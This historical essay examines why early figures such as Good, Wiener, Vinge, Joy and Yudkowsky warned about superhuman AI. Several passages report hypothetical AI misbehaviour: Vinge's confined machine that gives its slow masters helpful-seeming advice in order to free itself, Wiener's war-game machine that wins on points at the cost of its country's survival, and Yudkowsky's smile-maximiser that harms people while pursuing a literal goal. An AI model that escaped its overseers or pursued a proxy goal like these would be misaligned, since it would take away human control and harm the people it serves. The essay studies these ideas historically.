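Good told the statistician David Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that he was "provoked" to write the 1965 paper by Donald Hebb's 1949 book on the psychology of learning and by the Perceptron, an early neural network that Good had evaluated for IBM. That may explain why he wrote when he did, but the idea is probably older. In a footnote to the 1962 chapter, Good cites a remark he published in 1951, years before the Perceptron existed, as a source for the prediction of an "explosive" development in science. He also told Banks that he and Turing had discussed machine intelligence at Bletchley Park during the war.

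Curiosity is a plausible motive for these early versions. The 1962 chapter appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited and subtitled a collection of partly baked ideas. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, and added, "Oracles of the world unite!" When Banks asked where his mathematical creativity came from, he replied that "being interested is almost the entire answer".

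But curiosity doesn't explain everything Good published. Even in the joking chapter, he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. In 1965 he complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point about an intelligence explosion. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, went further and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, which he would have had no need to do if he merely enjoyed the puzzle. He seems to have been interested in the idea first, and then to have felt more strongly over the following decade that somebody ought to act on it.

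His career gives little sign that he issued the warning for money or advancement. IBM paid him as a consultant in 1959 and later offered him a job, and he first described the intelligence explosion in an IBM research lecture. But he turned the job down, and telling a computer manufacturer that its field might lead to human extermination was unlikely to win him one. His later professorship at Virginia Tech came with a 67% pay rise and no teaching, but his reputation rested on statistics. Banks introduces him with a long list of achievements that doesn't include the ultraintelligent machine.

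### "Survival" or "extinction"

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was warning about a machine that he wanted people to build soon, which makes it hard to see him simply as an early alarmist.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat suggests that because Good had helped to defeat Germany with some of the first electronic computers, he may have hoped in the crises of the 1960s that a machine could save the world again. This is plausible, and it fits Good's remark to Banks that he had gone back to secret government work after the war partly because the Cold War was heating up. But it is an outsider's guess, and the dates support only part of it. Barrat's list of crises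 includes the assassination of President Kennedy in November 1963, but Good had finished his first draft that April, according to the note that flyingpenguin quotes. He gave the first of the talks it was based on in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, which might well have affected how he wrote about survival. The crisis can't have given him the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he had already described in 1959.

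Barrat also found evidence that Good changed his mind. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, Good, then in his eighties, wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and close friend for about thirty years, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quoted his sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

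This is good evidence of what Good believed late in life, because he gained nothing by writing it and it went against his best-known sentence on the subject. However, it comes to us through Barrat, whose own book argues that superintelligence will probably end badly and who was delighted to find an ally. Barrat calls it a U-turn because he had thought of Good as an optimist, but that exaggerates the change. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had left open whether the result would be a utopia or extermination, and by 1970 he was asking for an organisation to handle the dangers. He had clearly lost his hope about rivalry between nations. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to make peace, but in 1998 he expected competition to prevent anyone from stopping.

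### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge came to the subject partly as a novelist. In his 1993 essay, he suggests that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effect of superhuman intelligence, because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do. They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only decades ahead. A writer can't easily describe the thoughts of characters far cleverer than the writer, or a world that such characters have remade.

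This explains why Vinge kept thinking about the problem, but not why he raised it outside his novels. At the NASA symposium he argued that people probably couldn't prevent superhuman machines or keep them confined. He thought laws against building them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with advice that seemed helpful to them but would also set you free. He also argued that building strict rules into a machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

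Vinge thought a warning was worthwhile even if all this was inevitable, because people would still set the initial conditions and small actions could have large effects, although it might be hard to know which actions would help. He recommended more research on joining human minds with computers, beginning with projects such as chess teams made up of a person and a program. He had hoped to show that this route was clearly safer than pure AI. He then admitted that he couldn't, though someone promoting a research programme would have had good reason to leave that out. Some of his own suggestions looked frightening, he explained, and humans had evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

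Vinge may have had a commercial motive, since he wrote novels about superhuman minds and the essay may have helped sell them, but he let anyone copy and distribute it for free. His tone suggests a mix of curiosity and responsibility. He confesses to "rampant technological optimism", but says he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Curiosity and excitement probably account for more of the essay than responsibility does, but his unease seems real.

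### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Responsibility is much easier to see in Wiener's career, and he acted on it before he made his best-known argument about machines. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a paper on work he had done for the military. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". Citing the experience of the atomic scientists, he wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of militarists. In 1949 he told Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, that he had refused to advise a company on automatic control equipment because he did not want to be responsible for the unemployment it could cause.

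These acts required sacrifices, though Wiener's secure post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made them bearable. In a passage from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he explained why he spoke in public as well as refusing in private. He wrote that the founders of the field were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable". They had started something with great possibilities for good and evil, and were handing it to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They couldn't suppress it, because others would develop it anyway. He thought the best they could do was to make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading.

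In his 1960 article, Wiener applied this attitude to machines that learn. He began with checkers programs that used records of past games to adjust how much weight they gave to factors such as mobility and captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmers. The programmers had therefore already lost full control of the machines' strategy, although the machines were inferior to people at almost everything else.

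He then considered a machine for deciding when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to use a war game, with rules for what counts as winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival. Wiener also gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped six months earlier.

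The machine in these examples does exactly what people told it to do. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

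Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces present-day fears of extinction to Wiener's article, and reads Wiener as suggesting that capable machines might question human control and try to reverse it. Wiener gives this reading some support when he compares machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. But this isn't his main argument, and his bottle factory example doesn't involve a machine that wants to dominate anyone.

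Wiener's article began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's committee on promoting human welfare, and its last part is about scientists. Fifty years in the development of science, he wrote, are like a day in a person's life, so individual scientists see only a small part of what they are contributing to. He concluded that they should use all their imagination to work out where their discoveries may lead. Curiosity about checkers programs gave him his example, but more than ten years earlier he had already published his reasons for speaking publicly. Of the early warners, he is the clearest case of someone motivated by professional responsibility.

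### Weizenbaum and the users of ELIZA

Weizenbaum's interest was at first an ordinary technical one. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions, without understanding any of them. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy.

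People's reactions to ELIZA disturbed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed that computers could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had expected people to see through ELIZA, but he came to think that even a short encounter with a simple program could produce powerful delusions in normal people.

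Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, ten years after his paper on ELIZA. Curiosity explains why he wrote the program, but not why he wrote the book. In it he argued that computers should not do certain things even if they can, including any task that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. He also wrote that scientists and engineers have an especially heavy responsibility because of their power, and that claiming a technology is inevitable does not excuse them from it. His family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, and he was writing soon after a war in Vietnam in which the American military relied on computers. Both probably made him more sensitive to experts who disclaim responsibility, so the reactions to ELIZA may have prompted the book without being its main cause.

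Weizenbaum's dissent hurt his standing among colleagues more than his finances or employment. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent in a review. Weizenbaum became an outsider in his own field, but he kept his professorship and later won a large audience as a critic of computers, especially in Germany. He did not write the book just to win the approval of other AI researchers. He may have wanted to reach a wider public, though nothing he did in the 1960s suggests that he was looking for one.

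### Joy's warning from inside the industry

Joy had more to lose in business than any of the others. When *Wired* published his article in April 2000, he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made powerful computers. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some of the research that such computers made possible. This proposal seems unlikely to have helped Sun's sales.

Bill Joy's reasons for his warning were partly technical. He had expected computer chips to stop improving at the old rate around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that this rate might continue until 2030, by which time machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil had described to him in 1998. He had also learned, from a career spent trying to make software reliable, that people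 overestimate their ability to design things, and he saw no reason why self-replicating robots would be an exception.

In his 2000 Wired article, Bill Joy wrote that he might be building tools for a technology that would replace humanity, and that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that better software made the world more dangerous. He kept working at Sun until 2003 and became a technology investor soon afterwards. This was consistent with the article, in which he had said only that such a day might come, but his sense of responsibility had a smaller effect on his career than Wiener's had. It is still hard to explain why he wrote the article without that sense of responsibility. Kurzweil had given him the idea during a conversation in a bar, and curiosity alone need not have led him to publish a warning.

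### The rewards of a bold prediction

This account may be too kind to the people who gave the warnings, because startling claims about machines attracted attention long before there was an AI industry. *The New York Times* invited Wiener to describe the coming machine age in 1949. He rewrote the article when the editor was dissatisfied with it, but the newspaper never ran it. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) reached readers only after a researcher found the manuscript in 2012. According to Brain Pickings, a late book in which he returned to these questions won a National Book Award after his death. A photograph in Banks's interview shows Good at the film studio where Stanley Kubrick was making *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Other thinkers debated Vinge's essay at length in the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, and Joy's article made him the best-known critic of his own industry.

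These writers could reasonably expect an audience, and some of them must have enjoyed having one, but that doesn't mean they needed to sound an alarm to get it. Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The prediction was as much a boast as a warning, and it became one of the most quoted in the history of the field.

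A desire for attention may explain why some of these authors made bold predictions, but it is a poor explanation for the gloomy part of them. Good put the promise and the danger in the same sentence, and people have mostly quoted the promise. Barrat complains that they usually leave out the condition about keeping the machine under control. Organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leaves it out, ending the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make". Graphcore, a maker of AI chips, presents Good as someone who believed that ultraintelligent machines would benefit humanity. If Good had wanted only to be quoted, he could have left out the warning.

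### Whose future they had in mind

These authors rarely gave concern for distant generations as a reason for their warnings. Wiener's 1960 article uses "generations" to measure how long people might take to understand a machine. The victims he described were usually his contemporaries. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, for example, he predicted an abrupt and final end to demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Weizenbaum's case against computer therapists holds even if one considers only present-day patients. Good's 1962 chapter covers unemployment and the overpopulation that would follow the end of disease, but does not mention people who might live centuries later.

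Their forecasts help to explain this. Good's guess of 1978 was then sixteen years away, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so most of their readers could expect to see it. Vinge even discussed immortality as something people then alive might obtain, and worried whether a mind that had grown for thousands of years would have any fellow feeling for the person it used to be. Turing allowed a thousand years, but he did so to show how near the danger was compared with the slow evolution of a rival animal, not to give a reason to care about people in the year 2900.

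Joy and Good came closest to a concern for the whole human future. Joy feared for the survival of the species, and Good wrote about "the survival of man". But neither based his argument on how many future lives were at stake. They may have cared about those lives without mentioning them, especially since few philosophers had yet made such an argument.

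## Hopes for superhuman technology that turned into warnings

In 1970 Good suggested an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, but nothing seems to have come of it. Thirty years later a small group of Americans set up the Singularity Institute, the first organisation that would work on the problem. They founded it to build a superintelligence quickly, not to warn anybody.

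If their hopes led them to notice the dangers, we would expect them to urge speed in their early writings and caution in their later ones, while still expressing the same hopes. Yudkowsky, the institute's main thinker, is a good test case because he did much of his thinking on public mailing lists whose archives survive.

### What the transhumanists wanted

The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the core of the movement to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The movement took shape in California in the 1980s. Max O'Connor, who had come from Britain in 1988 for a doctorate in philosophy, renamed himself Max More and founded the Extropy Institute with a man who called himself Tom Morrow. They chose the name in opposition to entropy. Space enthusiasts, cryonicists and programmers joined them, hoping to control biology,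 the brain and eventually all matter. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded a second organization, the World Transhumanist Association.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message to the extropians' list, Yudkowsky recalled his early hopes of copying his mind into a computer, walking through his favourite science-fiction worlds, building his own planet, thinking faster and without pain, and exploring the galaxy more or less forever.

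The extropians were an unlikely source of warnings. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* says that finding the dangers of enhancement greater than its benefits would seem to go against the ideology. Farman adds that members feared regulation and organised religion as threats to progress. But the extropians believed that superhuman machines were coming, while most other people in the 1990s didn't and so had no reason to wonder how such machines would behave.

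### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Yudkowsky joined the lists as a teenager, after leaving school early. At nine he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of several posts about his own mistakes, he says he grew up "allergized" to anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed such people wanted either easy applause or a ban on the technology.

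In 1996 Yudkowsky came across a sentence by Vinge about a point in history beyond which nobody can extrapolate, and decided at once how he would spend his life. That November, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity", which he thought would interest every human on Earth. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of minds smarter than ours. The essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yet Vinge had already raised the danger in a 1993 essay subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and had asked in its abstract whether people could guide events so as to survive.

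He could do so because he thought a superintelligence would automatically be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he explains that he had worked out his own ethics with his intelligence, so it seemed obvious to him that a much greater intelligence would do this far better. When somebody objected that cleverness doesn't make a person good, he dismissed the objection as a refusal to face how much intelligence matters. He had heard similar objections from his parents, who talked about experience and wisdom when he questioned their Judaism.

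By 1997 he had an argument for building a superintelligence whatever the danger. As he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that case doesn't affect the decision. If it has one, humans have failed to find it, and a superintelligence could. By this reasoning, people who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity were claiming either that this would be right or that nothing is right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

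An example with invented numbers helps to show what is wrong with this argument. Suppose building the machine is worth 10 if life has a meaning, not building it is worth 0, and everything is worth 0 if life has no meaning. If the probability that life has a meaning is *p*, building the machine has an expected value of 10*p*. This is greater than 0 for any *p* above 0, so the argument seems to work.

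But "life has no meaning" stood for a much narrower claim, that pure logic doesn't give a superintelligence the right motives. People would still prefer to stay alive if that were true. If their extinction is worth −100 in this case, building is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above about 91%. The possibility he had left out of the calculation could therefore determine whether building was worthwhile.

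In 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers", his name for superhuman minds, would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that they would leave people alive, since they might need the atoms. He told the list that he was prepared for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race to die painfully, and that his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

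This was a public statement that advanced AI could end humanity, so it counts as an early warning by the definition used here. But he was urging people to build it anyway. As long as he believed that whatever the machine did would be right, he saw no reason to oppose it, even if it might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky did already fear one technology, molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998, transhumanists were debating whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with it, and some imagined impregnable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and during the debate he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He decided that people had to build AI before anyone developed nanotechnology. He admits in *Raised in Technophilia* that this was what he had planned to do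 anyway, "but now, with a different reason".

Yudkowsky set out the details in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he revised over the next two years. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would come before nanotechnology. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and for politicians who didn't interfere. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted his allies to oppose the rules or find ways around them. The plan called for a non-profit institute, and in July 2000 he and his backers created one.

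### The premise that changed

Yudkowsky's first doubt came that same year, and he thought it called for only a minor repair. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls wondering whether some people would rather an AI didn't kill them even if life were meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer to live. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that might ignore this preference, so he began working out a fallback morality that programmers could put into the AI in case it didn't discover the right one itself.

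This turned into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. He now wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but he was still very hopeful. He considered a sceptic's story about an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that the machine has behaved badly. He thought that if programmers could give an AI the same understanding, they might not have to compromise at all. A chapter on policy gave a plus sign to "selective support" for the right projects and minus signs to regulation and the relinquishment that Joy had proposed a year earlier.

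Yudkowsky's thinking changed decisively in late 2002, when he asked what his 1997 designs would have done and concluded that they would have killed him and everybody else. Until then, he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he had not felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". As a boy he had worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had thought of the future itself as indestructible. He decided to stop and to say that he wasn't ready to write any code.

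Yudkowsky's best-known early warning is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness, for example from smiles, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might end up covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. While the machine was weak, pleasing people would be the easiest way for it to see smiles. Once it was powerful enough to make whatever it liked, making pictures would be easier. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of material it could use.

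In both his 1990s writings and this chapter, Yudkowsky thought that people could build a machine far cleverer than themselves, and that it would be able to do almost anything. In 1996 he also thought that any such machine would do what is right. By 2008 he thought that its behaviour would depend on the goals its makers gave it, and that very few goals would leave people alive if something so powerful pursued them. So he went from urging people to hurry to urging them to stop until they knew how to build it safely.

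The new premise isn't alarming by itself. When Yudkowsky later asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". That is true of cars too, so the conclusion also requires AI to be enormously powerful. Yudkowsky had believed it would be since he was a teenager, largely because he was looking forward to it.

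### What he still hoped for

Yudkowsky still looked forward to superhuman technology. In January 2002, between *Creating Friendly AI* and the break, he posted *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), about whether eternal life would be boring. That December he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend on it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a good superintelligence that would give the world better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it. But the institute's stated purpose changed. In 2000 it was to build an AI, and Yudkowsky and colleagues later described it as reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

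Like Yudkowsky, Legg wanted to build such machines and warned early about their dangers, but he thought this caution was self-defeating. In the comments below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that making an AI friendly would take longer than making the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that he had heard this from people who hadn't understood even the basic problems he had already solved, and that their plans looked like "automatic killers".

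This is hard to explain if fear was their only motive. Joy, who did not share their hope, drew the simpler conclusion that people should give up some of the research.

### Can his account be trusted?

Much of this story comes from posts Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about events six to twelve years earlier, and such recollections are poor evidence of causes. He was also writing to teach readers how to think, and a story about a clever boy who finally sees his error suits that purpose. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he warns that he doesn't trust his own reconstruction and asks people not to make him read his old writings because it is too painful.

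Others can read them, and they mostly support his account. The messages of 1996 and 1998 contain the call for speed and the certainty that superhuman minds would be ethical, and the plan of 1999 contains the race against nanotechnology. They also complicate his account, because he announced in 1998 that he accepted the death of the entire human race, so he had certainly considered the possibility, whatever he felt about it. His account of the break in late 2002 depends much more on his memory. The break might have been less sudden than he says, since he had by then been working on AI safety for about two years.

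The order of events also makes self-interest a weak but not absurd explanation for the change. He already had an institute and a donor, both committed to building an AI, and he says that in his field, admitting that you aren't ready to write code makes your status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". On the other hand, he became the leading authority on a problem that hardly anybody else was studying. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he claims that he wasn't out to build a career in AI in 1996. This is plausible, since he was 17 and wrote that year that everyone should hurry towards the end of the human era, but it is little evidence of his motives in 2002.

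### From boundless expansion to existential threat

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied, in historical context, why a whole movement, not just one man, began to talk about catastrophe. The sources are mainly American, date from the 1960s onward, and cover cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, which takes its title from Yudkowsky's essay, Taillandier (2021) finds three kinds of imagined future.

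In the Promethean future, individuals have unlimited freedom to remake themselves with technology. The spontaneous future comes about through the market, which uses knowledge that no single planner has. The scalar future depends on adding up everyone's interests rationally over the long term. Taillandier places all three within the attempts to rebuild liberalism after the Second World War and argues that they partly conflict. They differ on whether history is made by the individual, the market or someone who calculates on behalf of everyone.

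*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers visions of the future that range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. The first half of the title echoes the extropians, whose principles began with "boundless expansion". The essay distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future. The narratives behind them include revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and the reduction of existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term. On this account, a warning about AI can itself be a transhumanist idea, because people who expect a magnificent future have a great deal to lose.

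This helps to explain why the warnings took the form they did. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan is quite libertarian, with its volunteer programmers, new industry and advice on avoiding regulation. Concern for everyone's long-term interests belongs to the scalar future, and Bostrom soon turned it into a moral argument. But a history of ideas can only show which ways of thinking were available to a person. Many extropians thought in the same ways and never warned anybody. Yudkowsky's own change came from reconsidering whether intelligence brings goodness with it, which isn't a question about liberalism. He also kept opposing regulation for some time after he began to worry.

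### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres draw a much harsher conclusion from the same history. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual task, to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that people who promise "safe" general intelligence belong to the same project as people who just want to build it, and that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose.

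As evidence of descent from eugenics, they cite Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also point to the overlap in people and donors among several of the seven movements. Yudkowsky, for example, was an extropian, a singularitarian and a founder of rationalism. Finally, they cite attitudes within the movements. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the extropians' list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although he added that evolution was too slow for this to matter.

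Transhumanism's descent from Julian Huxley is less direct than the shared word suggests. His essay was about inner life and spiritual development and, as Farman points out, didn't mention technological prediction. The word came back in 1972 in a book by Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, who discussed Huxley's brother Aldous at length but never referred to Julian. Later transhumanists adopted Julian as an ancestor. Even an unbroken line of descent wouldn't explain why anyone spoke in 2001. Eugenicists also contributed a lot to modern statistics, but few people suspect statisticians of using it for eugenic ends.

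The movements do overlap, and they do exalt intelligence. Yudkowsky called intelligence the unfairest of the cards that life deals, but he wanted everybody to have more of it. By his own account, he wrote as a teenager that the strong could serve the weak only "by making others equally strong". Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they object to treating people as short of intelligence in the first place. To show that this attitude explains the warnings, though, they would need a passage in which someone's fear of AI depends on ranking some people above others, and Yudkowsky says that in 2002 he feared the death of all six billion people.

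Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the World Transhumanist Association, objected in 2023 that an earlier version of the argument lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything, including many on the left. Farman, who does not admire the movement, also records much variety in it, from free-market libertarians to a Black transhumanist liberation theology. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critique similar in spirit to Gebru and Torres's, Grba (2025) concedes that existential risk studies and effective altruism are not monolithic.

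Many early warners never belonged to the seven movements that Gebru and Torres group together. Of the fourteen people on the early list, only Yudkowsky and Bostrom clearly came out of organised transhumanism, though Vinge inspired it and Legg argued with its members. Wiener and Weizenbaum gave their warnings before most of the seven movements existed, and Joy was appalled by what he heard from Kurzweil. These cases refute the idea that people warned about AI only because they held the movements' ideology, but not Gebru and Torres's main argument, which is about why companies today want to build artificial general intelligence. The movements may also have had a lot to do with how widely the warnings were taken up, since Musk recommended Bostrom's book.

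Grba makes the narrower criticism that, under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, even a fair and sustainable world would count as a catastrophe, along with nuclear holocaust, if its technology never advanced much further. Nobody who only wanted people to survive would define catastrophe that way, so the definition is good evidence that Bostrom's warnings, like Yudkowsky's, came partly from hope for advanced technology.

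### The comparison with religious prophecy

Critics have long compared such people to prophets. Grba repeats the joke that the Singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduced Yudkowsky by comparing how implausible his beliefs seem with a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Gareth Watkins (2025) offers a theory of motive in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. He thinks Yudkowsky has always really been writing about, and against, death, and that stories of the end of the world appeal to people because they give history a shape and a meaning.

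Eliezer Yudkowsky had lost his parents' religion and come to believe in a future in which a benevolent higher mind would end pain. In 1998 he was writing about a "Final Dawn". Between 1996 and 2001 he kept the same plan while his reasons for it changed, as people often do with a belief they need. He describes this frankly in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008).

But all of this evidence concerns his earlier hope. He began to warn about AI when he gave up the most comforting part of that hope, the guarantee that a superior mind would look after us. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), he contrasts the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live and die by a few fixed rules, with a universe in which God prevents the worst from happening. The grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking beings, and nothing in the rules would protect them. Someone looking for consolation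 would hardly choose this view over the one he held in 1996.

Yudkowsky might still have needed to feel important. Someone who says that the world will end unless people solve a problem he is working on gives himself a very large part in history. Yudkowsky noticed this temptation. He says that in 2002 he refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because it would have been too flattering. He may not have escaped the temptation, however, and his own account is the only evidence that he did.

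Watkins emphasizes the death of Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda in 2004, at 19. Yudkowsky wrote a grieving and furious eulogy and gave $1,800 to the institute in his memory. The loss may well have strengthened his determination, but it can't have prompted his warning, which he had already given in 2001. A more general fear of death could have prompted it, since he listed the elimination of involuntary death among his aims that year. But that fear is common, doesn't depend on religion, and would have been an equally good reason to develop superhuman technology quickly.

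The form of a warning also doesn't distinguish a prophet from an engineer. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared it. Anyone who warns of an avoidable disaster, including a surveyor who reports a cracked dam, is in the same position, because the disaster doesn't happen if people listen.

Better evidence would come from how people respond when the facts change. If a need for an apocalypse drives them, they should find another one when the first stops being credible, and they should resist good news about AI even when it comes from research they asked for. Another test is whether people who have lost a religion are more common among those who warn than among programmers of the same age and background who don't. The explanation would be doubtful if warners gave up particular fears that experiments contradicted, or if people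 with no interest in salvation reached the same conclusion from ordinary engineering, as Wiener did in 1960 using the examples of a checkers program and a bottle factory.

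## Concern for the long-run future

Bostrom shared the transhumanists' hopes and turned them into a moral argument that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else a person could do.

The longtermist argument depends on how many people could live in the future. Suppose a quadrillion people will live if humanity survives this century, and that their lives matter as much as ours. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a billion lives on average. Someone who believes this has a reason to warn about AI even if disaster seems unlikely and wouldn't come until long after their death.

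The premise about equal worth is more controversial than it looks. Most people would agree that it's wrong to bury nuclear waste where it will poison somebody in 500 years, although the victim doesn't exist yet. But extinction leaves no such future victim, because it prevents future people from ever existing. So the argument also has to assume that it's a loss when a good life never begins. People with a person-affecting view deny this. They think outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the empty future afterwards isn't a further loss.

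Concern for the long-run future predicts some unusual behaviour that fear for one's own children does not. A person with this motive should care far more about a disaster that kills everybody than about one that kills nearly everybody. They should also take an interest in risks that others consider too small to matter, and accept very long delays to a useful technology in return for slightly more safety.

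### From nuclear war to the stars

The astronomer Carl Sagan did a version of the calculation in a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. He assumed that the population would stay the same, that people would live about 100 years, and that a successful species lasts about ten million years. For a world of five billion people, this gives 500 trillion people yet to be born. By that measure, Sagan wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

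The following year, in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between losing 99% and losing everyone was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

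Neither man was writing about AI. From 1984 onwards, anyone who wanted to warn about machines could have used the argument, but Vinge and Joy did not use it.

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks mentioned future generations only briefly, as a factor that multiplies the harm of an existential disaster. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) made them its main subject and estimated how many potential lives are lost for every moment that humanity delays colonizing space.

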